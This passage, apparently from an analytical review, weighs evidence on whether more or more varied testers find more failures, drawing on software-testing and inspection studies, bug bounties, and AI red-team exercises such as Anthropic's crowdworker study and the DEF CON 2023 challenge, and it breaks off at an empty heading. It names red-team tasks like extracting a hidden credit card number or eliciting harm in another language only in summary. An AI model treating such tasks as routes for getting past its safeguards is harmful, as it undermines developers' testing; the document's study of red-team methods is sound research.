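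Reynolds and Lewis had run a timed strategy exercise more than 100 times in 12 years, with groups averaging 16 people. They report that gender, ethnicity and age did not correlate with performance, though they give no figures. They then measured cognitive diversity in six recent teams with a questionnaire called the AEM cube. It measures whether people prefer to apply existing knowledge or generate new knowledge when facing a new situation, and whether they prefer to use their own expertise or organise that of others. They calculated each team's diversity as the standard deviation of its members' scores. The three teams that finished in good time were more diverse on both scales than the three that were slower or never finished.

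If diversity had no effect, the three most diverse of six teams would also be the three fastest one time in 20, since there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. That is borderline evidence even for a single test planned in advance. Reynolds and Lewis turned to this measure after others had failed to explain their results, and anyone who tries several measures on six teams has a good chance of finding one that fits. They call the findings "indicative" and write that they were continuing with a larger sample, but the title does not include this caution.

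The exercise also had the whole group work on a single strategy. The questionnaire measures how people like to approach change, which may have little to do with the prompts they would try on a chatbot. An employer that gave it to red-team applicants would have no evidence that people with different scores find different failures.

### Shared errors among AI engineers

A field experiment with AI engineers comes much closer to measuring what red teams need to know, because it compared each person's errors with other people's. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited about 400 engineers, most of them from a university machine-learning course and 60 of them freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in job applications. The programs then made a total of 8.2 million predictions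 for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received training data that was unrepresentative of the population, and another received representative data. The other two received the unrepresentative data with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a plain-language guide to correcting the problem. To check for bias, the researchers compared predictions for pairs of people who were identical except for gender.

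Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. They found no evidence that women or members of ethnic minorities wrote less biased programs. This counts against a common argument for demographic diversity, that people from a disadvantaged group will notice bias that others overlook. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study supports weaker conclusions about them than about women, who made up 29%.

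The mix of engineers did matter. Prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly gender, so that two men were more likely to be wrong about the same people in the same direction. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's, although the women's programs were no more accurate. The mathematics resembles that of two testers who miss the same failures. If two programs have equally large errors with a correlation of *r*, then

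error variance of their average = error variance of one program × (1 + *r*) / 2.

If the errors of two programs had a hypothetical correlation of 0.4, averaging the programs would reduce the error variance by 30%, compared with 50% if the errors were uncorrelated. The four-page summary of the experiment does not give the actual correlations, so it is unclear whether the benefit of mixing was large enough to influence a hiring decision.

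This is some of the best evidence that demographic differences can be associated with different mistakes. The result does not depend on how well people get on, because the engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. But it does not establish that men and women find different failures. Cowgill and colleagues could randomly assign training data but not gender, so the pattern may reflect differences in education or experience that an employer could ask about directly. Averaging also improves predictions when errors cancel out, while a red team benefits only when one person finds a failure that another misses. To test whether men and women find different failures, a developer could have people of similar ability attack the same system separately, then compare how much the lists of failures overlap for two men, two women, and a man and a woman.

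## Adding more testers: a classroom experiment and bug bounties

A second tester usually finds some problems the first missed, even if both are of the same type. Before crediting diversity for a team's results, an employer therefore needs to know how much comes from adding people. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) measured this in a software testing experiment.

### 130 students and a text editor

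The 130 participants were students on a software-testing course in Helsinki. They looked for defects in jEdit, a text editor. The researchers had planted about two dozen defects in each of two sets of features, and the editor also had defects of its own. In the first year, 79 students had two hours for each set. In the second year, 51 students tested only one set, had no time limit, and reported spending 9.9 hours on average. In both years, 55% of the grade for the exercise depended on how many defects a student found.

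The students worked alone, and the researchers simulated groups afterwards. They matched each report to a numbered defect, put the students in 10,000 random orders, and counted how many new defects each successive student added. Averaging these running totals over all the orders gave the expected number of defects found by a group of a given size. This saved the researchers from checking more than 22 million possible groups of five. The simulated groups are a pure case of pooled search because their members never spoke to each other.

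On the features that students tested in both years, one student without a time limit found 11.3 defects on average. Five students with two hours each found 19.3, or 71% more, in almost the same total time. Even two time-limited students found 12.1, in four hours combined. Results also varied less for groups. The middle 90% ran from 4 to 18 defects for one student without a time limit and from 15 to 24 for five time-limited students.

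The gains shrank as groups grew because fewer defects were left to find, which Mäntylä and Itkonen call a ceiling effect. The second time-limited student added 4.5 defects, the tenth added 1.0, and each student beyond the fortieth added about 0.3. The testers' finds also overlapped more than they would by chance. One student found 14% of the roughly 54 known defects in this set. Five such students would have found about 29 if their misses had been independent, but they found only 19. The variance formula predicts this shortfall when some defects are hard for everyone to find.

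Mäntylä and Itkonen also compare 13 results from five studies of testing, document inspection and usability checks. Adding a second person increased the number of distinct problems found by 25% to 78%, and by about half on average. The increase tended to be larger where individuals found little. In one inspection study, for example, coverage rose from 9% to 16%.

Testers need not differ to produce these gains, because even identical testers miss different defects by chance. Mäntylä and Itkonen advise managers to use a "heterogeneous crowd" but acknowledge that their data cannot separate differences in what testers know or notice from chance variation in what they try.

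An experiment by Wood and colleagues, cited by Mäntylä and Itkonen, varied both the number of testers and their techniques. One tester found 56.5% of the defects and two found 73.0%, so a second person added 16.5 percentage points. Pairs who used different techniques found 74.8%, compared with 72.1% for pairs who used the same one, a gain of only 2.7 points. Mixing techniques helped more in the railway-signalling experiment, where mixed pairs had an expected lead of 5.5 points over two code checkers.

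### Dividing a fixed number of hours

An employer with a fixed budget has to choose between more people and more time for each. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl treated this as an optimisation problem in a 2012 conference paper. They found, according to Mäntylä and Itkonen, that the best number of people depends on the total hours available and on how the chance of finding each defect grows with time.

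A simple formula shows why. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that a randomly chosen tester finds a particular defect within *t* hours. If *n* testers divide *T* hours equally and work separately, then

chance that at least one finds it = 1 − (1 − *p*(*T*/*n*))ⁿ.

The expected number of defects found is the sum of these chances over all the defects, and the best *n* maximizes that number. The table applies the formula to one defect and a budget of ten hours, under four invented assumptions. In the first three rows, every tester has a 20% chance of finding the defect in two hours of fresh, productive work.

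| Assumption | One tester for ten hours | Five testers for two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| All testers alike, steady pace | 67% | 67% |
| All alike, first hour spent learning the program | 63% | 43% |
| All alike, chance halves after two hours | 48% | 67% |
| Half have a 40% chance every two hours, half never find it | 46% | 67% |

When testers are alike and work at a steady pace, dividing the hours among them makes no difference. Time spent learning the program favours a single tester, because each of five people would have to learn it. With a budget of only two hours, two people would spend all their time learning the program and find nothing. Fatigue and differences between testers both favour the group, in this example by almost the same amount.

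The 71% advantage in the classroom could therefore come from either. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest four causes, of which only the first concerns differences between people: different people find different defects, deadlines make people work faster, testers stop noticing defects in something they have looked at for hours, and students without a time limit keep testing after they stop finding anything.

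The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers did not assign students to the two conditions at random. The time-limited group worked under supervision and had a separate session on other features of the same editor, which may have helped. The other group worked unsupervised and reported its own hours.

Biffl and Halling's study of people inspecting a requirements document found little advantage in dividing the same total time among more inspectors. One inspector found 18% of the defects in four hours, and two found 16% in two hours each. With six hours in total, one inspector found 21% and three found 22.5%. The researchers counted what each person had found after two hours but set no deadline, and Mäntylä and Itkonen think a real one would have changed the result. An experimenter could isolate the effect of using different people by comparing five testers who each have one two-hour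 session with one tester who has five such sessions on different days.

### The cost of duplicates and false reports

Larger groups also produce more reports that someone has to read and reject. The table shows the reports a developer would receive, calculated from Mäntylä and Itkonen's averages for the two-hour testers.

| Testers | Distinct defects | Duplicate reports | False reports | Share of reports that add a defect |
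|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 65% |
| 5 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 8.5 | 42% |
| 10 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 17.3 | 28% |

The first student and the tenth each send in about nine reports, but the first student's include 7.6 new defects and the tenth's only one. Each student tests for two hours. If a developer takes 15 minutes to read a report, reading each student's reports takes another 2.3 hours. The total work per new defect is then about 34 minutes for the first student and more than four hours for the tenth.

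To find the best group size, Mäntylä and Itkonen used the F-score, which combines coverage (*E*) with the share of reports that are valid (*V*):

F = 2*EV* / (*E* + *V*).

If duplicates take no effort to handle, the score for these testers peaks at 17 people. If a duplicate is as bad as a false report, it peaks at five. For testers without a time limit, the peaks are at seven and three people, respectively. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the F-score gives equal weight to coverage and the share of reports that are valid, whereas a developer who fears one catastrophic failure may be willing to read hundreds of useless reports to find it.

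Duplicates also have some value, because they confirm that a defect is real and suggest that users are likely to meet it. This benefit was clearer in a 2011 machine-learning experiment, an early counterpart to public testing of AI systems. In *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues asked 48 students to check a program that sorted messages into four topics, including cars and religion. The program had misfiled 12% to 15% of the almost 200 messages in each set. The students had ten minutes per set and could see the verdicts of 0, 1, 6 or 11 earlier testers.

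| Earlier testers | Errors found in total | Errors left | Errors that the earlier testers passed as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 15.8 | – |
| 1 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Twelve people thus found less than twice as many errors as one person. But the group of 11 marked fewer errors as correct than the group of six did. Shinsel and colleagues attribute this to overlap. In the group of six, people rarely checked the same message, so one person's wrong verdict usually stood, while in the group of 11, others could outvote it.

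Method and ability also mattered. Students who began with the messages for which the program's confidence was lowest found roughly as many errors as other students did with the next larger crowd. One earlier tester performed almost three times as well as the others. He would have been the obvious person for an employer to hire, but the researchers excluded him from the crowds because he would have left the new participants little to do.

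### Why bug hunters move on

Companies have run a much larger version of this experiment through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that the number of bugs grew with the number of participants raised to the power of 1.10. By that formula, a programme with twice as many participants would find about 2.14 times as many bugs.

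Their model of an individual hunter assumes that each find makes another less likely. The probability of reaching the next find is β times the probability of reaching the last, where β is less than one, so the chance of *k* further finds is βᵏ. If β is 0.5, for example, the chance of five further finds is about 3%.

Later bugs pay more, but not enough to offset the falling chance of finding them. Within one programme, total rewards grew roughly as *k*^1.40, while the frequency of a hunter's *k*th find fell as *k*^−1.85. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get an expected payoff of *k*^−0.45, which at the tenth bug is about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes, the payoff rises slightly with *k*, so a hunter does better by moving to a new programme. When new programmes launched, existing ones received fewer reports.

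Maillart and colleagues conclude that each hunter brings a unique combination of "skills and mindset" and runs out of bugs that combination can uncover. They advise companies to put resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping hunters who have already done well. This is one of the most direct arguments for variety in the testing literature, but the researchers did not measure anyone's skills or mindset. They say the idea still needs a fuller definition and "a testable theory".

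The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes, and it may arise because companies with more bugs to find attract more hunters. In the classroom, where the software stayed the same, ten testers found 3.4 times as many defects as one, whereas an exponent of 1.10 would imply 12.6 times as many. A company therefore cannot use the exponent to predict how many more bugs its next recruit will find.

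The totals also do not show that a hunter's chance of finding another bug falls with each find. According to Maillart and colleagues, the share of hunters who earn more than *x* bounties in a programme falls as *x*^−1.63. If that holds throughout the range, only 32% of hunters with more than one bounty earn more than two, but 86% of those with more than ten earn more than eleven. This pattern would arise if a few hunters were far more productive than the rest and most hunters left early. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone searched, so they could not distinguish hunters who had run out of ideas from those who had found better pay elsewhere.

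### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024, Google raised its top bounty for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) covers 957 distinct bugs that 487 hunters found in the two years around the change. The number of bugs found rose from 35 to 48 a month. It is unclear whether the higher rewards caused this overall increase, but there is stronger evidence that they caused the increase in the most sensitive systems, where hunters found three more bugs a month.

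Hunters who had taken part before the change found more of these serious bugs afterwards, which counts against the idea that they had run out of bugs they could find. At least some had apparently been holding back effort because Google paid too little for it. A company that followed the advice to favour newcomers over proven hunters could have missed those bugs.

Newcomers contributed too. About as many joined each month as before, but a small group of them were now highly productive, while the vast majority never found a valid bug. Wang and colleagues suggest that the productive newcomers may have had more experience, put in more effort or moved from other companies' bounties. None of these explanations requires the newcomers to think differently from existing hunters.

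### Bounties for AI systems and shared tools

AI developers now run bounties of their own. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), Google's bounty covers attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, and OpenAI's focuses on security flaws in ChatGPT and its programming interface. Anthropic's model safety bounty is invitation-only. There are also bias bounties, which *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) defines as programmes that pay outsiders to report AI-related biases. Twitter ran an early one on its image-cropping algorithm.

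The rules of a bounty help determine who takes part. A bounty that pays only for security flaws gives a Yoruba speaker no reason to report that a chatbot has missed an insult in Yoruba, however many people it attracts. In an invitation-only bounty, the developer can choose people with a range of backgrounds, but this excludes anyone the developer hasn't thought of.

AI has also made reports much easier to write, but someone still has to check them. Bounty platforms say submissions have more than doubled since early 2026, according to *MobileCybench* (2026). The networking tool curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports, and their quality later rose so much that maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones.

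Invalid reports were common even among those that HackerOne has made public. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, counted 1,400 out of 9,942. They also found that in borderline cases, high-reputation hunters tended to get more favourable decisions than others with nearly identical reports. Bounty records may therefore understate what newcomers find.

Platforms have responded with rules that restrict newcomers most. Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they earn a bounty, and the Node.js programme on HackerOne blocks those without a track record. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, modelled a general increase in the cost of taking part. In their main example, the number of expert hunters falls from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by 9%, because attackers reach more bugs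 first. The company breaks even if processing is moderately expensive and gains if it costs more. But Oyama and colleagues treat all expert hunters as identical, so their model underestimates the loss if the people who leave would have found different bugs from those who stay.

The Linux kernel project's experience suggests that when many people search in the same way, they find the same bugs. The developer Willy Tarreau wrote, in a message quoted by Willison (2026), that the project's security list received between five and ten reports a day by spring 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the recent reports were correct, but every day two people now reported the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Slashdot's *Linus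 Torvalds* reports. They often found the same bug on the same day. The project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

Part of the increase in duplicates comes from volume alone, because five times as many correct reports make about 25 times as many pairs that could match. Even so, the kernel's experience suggests that an employer who hires testers from ten countries may still get many duplicate reports if it gives them all the same attack software. To measure the software's effect, the employer could give some testers a different tool and compare how often two people report the same failure when they share a tool and when they don't.

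## Inspection teams chosen for different methods or thinking styles

In a software inspection, people read a document or program and list its defects without running anything. Many inspections cover the requirements document, which is written before the program and describes what it should do. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025), a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University, cites internal NASA data in which about 40% of the defects in software products came from requirements defects that reviewers overlooked.

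Inspections allow unusually direct tests of team composition. All the readers work on the same document, and researchers know roughly how many defects it contains, often because someone planted them. The readers usually work alone and hand in separate lists of defects, so researchers can merge any set of lists into the results of a "virtual team", as Mäntylä and Itkonen did with software testers, and can group readers by degree subject, personality or reading method.

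Even large groups of inspectors can miss many defects. The Tsinghua researchers describe an experiment by Kantorowitz in which one team of three students found 35% of the defects in a document and nine such teams together found 78%. If the teams' misses had been independent, nine teams would have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or 98%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the students' shared training and method. They may be right, but under the variance formula, a shortfall is expected whenever some defects are hard for everyone, so identifying the cause requires an experiment that varies the training or the method.

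### What an inspection meeting adds

Inspectors traditionally meet after the individual reading, but virtual teams omit this meeting. The omission would matter if the discussion revealed many new defects. Watts Humphrey, who wrote widely on software quality, claimed that about 25% of defects are first found at the meeting. Lawrence Votta examined 50 design inspections in industry and put the figure at about 5%.

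Meetings can also lose defects when a reader notices something but the group never records it. Porter and colleagues had graduate students inspect requirements documents and found that the gains from meetings were as small as in Votta's study, and that these losses cancelled them out. Virtual teams are therefore a reasonable approximation of real ones.

This supports the earlier advice that red team testers work alone and then pool their results. The team should keep every tester's written list, whatever it decides in the meeting, and expect few new failures from the discussion. A meeting may still be worth holding to remove duplicates and false reports.

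### Teams chosen for thinking style

Miller and Yin (2004), in *A cognitive-based mechanism for constructing software inspection teams*, proposed choosing inspectors directly for cognitive diversity. They wanted to minimise what the inspectors have in common, and argued that a team whose members process information differently will find the largest number of different defects.

*Using Learning Styles of Software Professionals to Improve their Inspection Team Performance* (Goswami, Walia and Singh, 2015) reports that this line of research used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types, to form teams of people who differed as much as possible. Goswami and colleagues consider its success limited and attribute this to the questionnaire, which measures personality rather than how people take in information.

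Personality type may also be related to reviewing ability. When 64 students took the Myers-Briggs test and reviewed code, those who preferred intuition and thinking did better than the others. If that is generally true, a team that includes every type will include some weaker reviewers, and the different problems they find would have to make up for their weaker performance.

Goswami and colleagues used a questionnaire about learning styles instead. The Index of Learning Styles has 44 questions, 11 for each of four scales: active or reflective, sensing or intuitive, visual or verbal, and sequential or global. Someone who gives ten "visual" answers and one "verbal" answer has a strong visual preference.

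Nineteen software professionals completed the questionnaire, then each spent an hour alone inspecting a ten-page description of a loan-management system, using the same checklist. The description contained 30 planted defects. For each team size from two to ten, the researchers grouped the inspectors by similarity of style into as many clusters as the team had members. They then formed every possible team of that size and counted how many clusters its members came from.

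Teams of five from a single cluster found 13.4 defects on average (45% coverage), while teams of five from five different clusters found 17.5 (58%). A 30% gain from a free questionnaire would be valuable to any employer, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

The comparison between similar and dissimilar teams does not separate style from ability. With 19 readers in five clusters, at most three clusters can have five or more members, so all the "similar" teams come from at most three groups of people. If those people were weak inspectors, their teams would do badly regardless of style. Goswami and colleagues also found that the most effective style group had more experience of requirements work than the next most effective. They conclude that dissimilar readers overlap less in the defects they find, but a fair test would compare teams whose members found the same number of defects when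 working alone.

Goswami and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for every team size above two, but these p-values also overstate how certain the result is. Nineteen people can form 11,628 teams of five, and each person belongs to 3,060 of them, so one productive reader with an unusual style can raise the average of many dissimilar teams. A significance test that treats these overlapping teams as independent observations will make almost any pattern look statistically significant.

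They call the relationship between dissimilarity and defects found "strong", but their own figures are modest. For teams of five the correlation is 0.27, which explains 7% of the variation. For teams of ten it is 0.06, which explains 0.4%. (For teams of three, the printed correlation of 0.387 and the printed 1.5% of variation explained contradict each other.)

The questionnaire's validity is open to question. Goswami and colleagues cite evidence for it from a paper co-written by Richard Felder, who helped devise the learning-style model behind the questionnaire. They cite another article by Felder, "Are learning styles invalid? (Hint: No!)", as evidence of the model's popularity, but its title shows that the validity of learning styles is disputed.

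A person's label can also depend on a single answer. One participant gave six "reflective" answers and five "active", six "visual" and five "verbal", and six "sequential" and five "global". Changing one of the six answers on any of these scales would reverse the label. Goswami and colleagues used such labels to study which types of defect people with each style find. They left out the visual–verbal scale because they said nobody preferred "verbal", but two of the ten participants whose scores they print did prefer it.

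A questionnaire based on a mistaken theory could still be useful if its scores predicted which defects people find. To test this, a researcher could use the scores to choose teams of new readers in advance, then see whether the members' findings overlap less than in random teams of equal ability. Goswami, Walia and Rathod (2016), in *Using learning styles to staff and improve software inspection*, report two more industrial studies in which teams with diverse styles did better, and the dissertation *Using Learning Styles to Improve Software Requirements Quality* describes a series of studies at universities and companies. These repetitions make it less likely that the result is due to chance, but they come from the same small line of research and would not correct a weakness in the design they repeat.

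### Combining code reading with testing

An employer can also diversify a team by assigning its members different methods. Software researchers have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by comparing code reading with two kinds of testing. A code reader works out what each part of a program does by reading the code. A functional tester chooses inputs based on the program's description, without looking at the code, while a structural tester chooses inputs that make every branch of the code run.

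*An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) tested all three techniques with 47 students working on small programs. Used alone, the techniques were about equally effective, and the best one depended on the program and its defects. Combining them was consistently "much more effective".

Much of the benefit of adding a colleague who uses a different technique probably comes from having a second person. In the experiment that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, *Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (Wood, Roper and colleagues, 1997), adding a colleague who used the same technique produced about 85% of the gain from adding one who used a different technique. The two 1997 papers share three authors and may draw on the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

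Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. Glenford Myers had 59 professional programmers test a small program, and every pairing of techniques beat a single technique, though the number of defects found varied widely from person to person. Richard Selby compared all six possible pairs of code readers, functional testers and structural testers. A code reader with a functional tester and two code readers were the best pairs, so his results give no reason to retrain one of two good code readers in another method.

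### Giving each reader a separate perspective

Readers of requirements documents usually use a checklist or no set method. Porter and Votta argue in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* that both leave everyone to search unsystematically. The alternative is to give each reader a scenario, a procedure for finding certain defects. In defect-based reading, each person looks for one class of defect, such as inconsistencies within the document. In perspective-based reading, each person reads as someone who will depend on the document, such as a user or tester.

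In an earlier paper with the same main title, Porter, Votta and Basili divided 48 graduate students into 16 teams that used some combination of the three approaches. Students found the most defects with scenarios and were especially good at finding the kinds their scenarios covered. The Tsinghua researchers quote detection rates from Porter's work of 32.5% with no set method, 36.5% with a checklist and 51.5% with a systematic reading technique.

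Attempts to repeat this success had mixed results. Basili and colleagues found that teams of professional developers at NASA covered more defects when they used perspective-based reading, both in general documents and in NASA's own. In an experiment with 18 practitioners inspecting software designs, teams with separate perspectives found 41% more distinct defects than teams with checklists. But Sandahl and colleagues found no significant advantage for defect-based reading over checklists, and Miller and colleagues found none on either of the two documents they borrowed from Porter. In a large student experiment by Halling and colleagues, individuals did significantly better with a checklist, although scenarios worked better for the defects the scenarios targeted.

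Even the successful experiments leave the role of diversity unclear. A team with three different scenarios may beat a team with three copies of a checklist simply because a scenario is a better tool. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers need to compare teams whose members each use a different scenario with teams whose members all use the same one.

Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio studied inspection teams made up of more than a hundred undergraduates. Teams whose members had different roles found the same percentage of defects as teams whose members all had the same role. The roles may not have changed the students' reading enough, because a student told to read "as a user" and another told to read "as a tester" still go through the same pages with the same knowledge, and may notice the same things.

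### Mixed methods compared with mixed degrees

The Tsinghua researchers used the same people to test both assigned differences and differences in background. They recruited 23 engineering students at Ohio State University, including 11 in computer science and 10 in electrical engineering. Over three days, the students learned two techniques that the researchers had picked for having little in common.

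Students using the checklist answered yes-or-no questions while reading. Each student using the modelling technique built a simplified working model of the system in a software tool, which ran the model through various situations and printed the results for the student to check. In each test, about half the students used each technique. The documents contained naturally occurring defects, and the researchers estimated their number.

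The table shows the share of defects that every member of a virtual team would miss.

| Document size | Team size | All use the checklist | All use modelling | Half use each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Small | 4 | 5% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| Medium | 2 | 50% | 26% | 22% |
| Medium | 4 | 32% | 15% | 4% |
| Large | 2 | 53% | 29% | 25% |
| Large | 4 | 37% | 14% | 7% |

The mixed team did best in all six comparisons, even though half its members used the weaker technique, because the techniques found different problems. Modelling was better at showing which functions were missing or should not have been there, while the checklist was better at showing which ones the document described incorrectly.

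For pairs, choosing a good technique still mattered more than mixing techniques. On medium-sized documents, switching both members from the checklist to modelling cut the share of defects missed by 24 percentage points, and then switching one of them back to the checklist cut it by another four. In teams of four, the same two changes cut it by 17 and 11 points. After two people have used modelling, more of the remaining defects are presumably ones that it tends to miss, so a third and fourth person help more by using the checklist.

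Mixing degree subjects had no such benefit. Pairs of one computer scientist and one electrical engineer missed slightly more than same-subject pairs in 11 of 12 comparisons, though no difference was statistically significant. On medium-sized documents, for example, mixed pairs with checklists missed 48%, while the two kinds of same-subject pair missed 46% and 44%.

The formula of Littlewood and colleagues measures both kinds of difference by how far a mixed pair's misses fall below the average for the two matched pairs. Mixing techniques gives a value of 7 points on small documents and 16 points on medium and large ones, while mixing degree subjects gives a value between −0.5 and −3 points. The true value cannot be negative, so the small deficits are probably due to chance, and the best estimate is that a second degree subject added nothing.

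That estimate is uncertain. The Tsinghua researchers state that one of their tests of degree subject was unlikely to miss a real difference. But for pairs that used modelling on small and medium documents, they report only a 5% to 18% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. They also count virtual teams that share members as separate observations in their significance tests, as the learning-style studies do. The miss rates are themselves estimates from a model that separates missed defects the reader lacked the knowledge to recognise from those the reader could have recognised but overlooked. The researchers inferred each reader's knowledge from the other defects that reader found. A stricter rule for inferring it changed some estimates but none of the conclusions.

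### Assigning methods or hiring different people

In this experiment, assigning different methods had a larger effect than recruiting from a second discipline, and it also costs an employer less. A developer can quickly change its testers' methods without replacing anyone, then check whether overlap falls. On a red team, for example, two testers might work through the developer's list of prohibited content while two others hold long conversations as ordinary customers would.

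The result depends on methods that make people search differently. The Tsinghua researchers advise using techniques that are as different as possible, and the students in Fusaro and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from having different roles. An employer cannot assume that giving people different instructions will change how they search.

Computer science and electrical engineering are also closely related. All the students had the same lessons in inspection and read the same documents, and the Tsinghua researchers think this shared knowledge outweighed anything their degrees had taught them. An engineer and a nurse would differ far more, and no checklist can teach an engineer in three days what a nurse knows about how patients describe their symptoms. Methods can replace hiring only where the team already knows enough to recognise a failure. As a partial remedy, the Tsinghua researchers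 suggest giving readers different information. Some could work from the written requirements while others talk directly to the people who will use the system.

Goswami and colleagues cite research by Jeffrey Carver at major software organisations, in which engineers with non-technical degrees found significantly more requirements defects than engineers with technical degrees. This is a reason not to reject applicants with non-technical degrees, but it is not evidence that they find different defects.

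Assigned methods may suit some people better than others. Carver's dissertation, *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, describes early signs that detailed instructions help inexperienced inspectors find more defects but cause experienced ones to find fewer. If the same is true of red teaming, a new tester might do best with a step-by-step procedure for checking drug doses, and an experienced pharmacist with only the subject and time to explore it.

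## Who found what in AI red-team exercises

AI red-team exercises have involved far more people than the inspection experiments, but their organisers have seldom recorded enough to test whether team composition affects what testers find. Showing that a team found more failures because it was varied requires a less varied team for comparison, the same time and tasks for both, and a record of who found each failure. No major published exercise appears to have had all three. The records are more useful for identifying which failures a tester needs particular knowledge to find, such as knowledge of a language or a profession.

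### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at the AI developer Anthropic, in which 324 people in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful. The researchers recruited all but 17 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually on five topics the worker chose, and workers could do more than one task.

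Only 115 workers completed a demographic survey. Of these, 52% were women, 82% were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. Nobody was under 25, and about two-thirds had a degree, twice the share in the US population. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not tell whether workers from different backgrounds tried different attacks or succeeded at different rates.

The crowd was also less varied in practice than its size suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, or about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. If 5% of the recruits had spoken a particular language, the crowd would have included 16 speakers, but probably only two or three of them would have been among the 50 busiest workers. Some workers reused a single template with different words, which let them complete more paid tasks without thinking of anything new. An employer that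 recruits a varied crowd and pays by volume may therefore get most of its attempts from a few people.

Workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful, and some workers were much more effective than others. The researchers could tell which attempts came from the same worker, so they could have combined workers' results into virtual teams, as Mäntylä and Itkonen did with software testers. That would have shown how quickly a team finds more failures as people are added, but not whether a mix of ages or ethnicities makes it find them faster.

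The attacks that the crowd did not try are more informative. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code, and Ganguli and colleagues think that a crowd with more experts might have done so. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found types of successful attack that the crowd had not tried. This fits the claim that different people find different failures. However, the staff knew the models well and worked under different conditions, so their results provide little evidence about demographic diversity. The researchers listed "Who should red team and why?" as an open question.

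### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days at the hacker conference DEF CON. The models came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers wanted "broad engagement with diverse stakeholders", according to their summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Most participants were conference visitors, but the organisers also flew in 220 students from 18 states.

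Participants chose among 21 tasks and competed for points. The top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the number of conversations on each task. The table compares some of these numbers with an even split across all 21 tasks.

| Task: get the model to … | Conversations | Share of all 17,469 |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 13.5% |
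| Do mathematics wrongly | 1,668 | 9.5% |
| *Equal share for each task* | *832* | *4.8%* |
| Do harm in another language that it does not do in English | 414 | 2.4% |
| Give false information about citizens' rights | 275 | 1.6% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 1.1% |

The language task drew half as many conversations as it would have if they had been spread evenly across the tasks, even though a varied crowd should have had an advantage at it. People may have avoided it because they spoke only English, or because other tasks looked easier or more fun. Either way, an organiser who wants participants to use their different languages probably has to assign or reward that work.

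Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. Some of the accepted submissions reported the same failure. For example, the people who obtained the credit card number found at most eight leaks between them, counting one per model, though a developer might count more if different routes to the number need different repairs. The total from a public event can therefore be much larger than the number of different failures found. According to ITPro Today, participants found it harder to make the chatbots break their rules than to make them state falsehoods.

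The average participant had 1.2 accepted submissions, and the winner had 21. The slides do not show how long each person spent, so the winner may have been more skilled, more persistent or both. If skill explains even half of this gap, ability varied far more than it did among the agents in Hong and Page's simulation.

The slides divide the results by task, not by participants' background. The students and the hackers had the same tasks and models, so the organisers could have compared how much each group's findings overlapped if they had recorded each person's group and testing time.

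### Singapore's nine national teams

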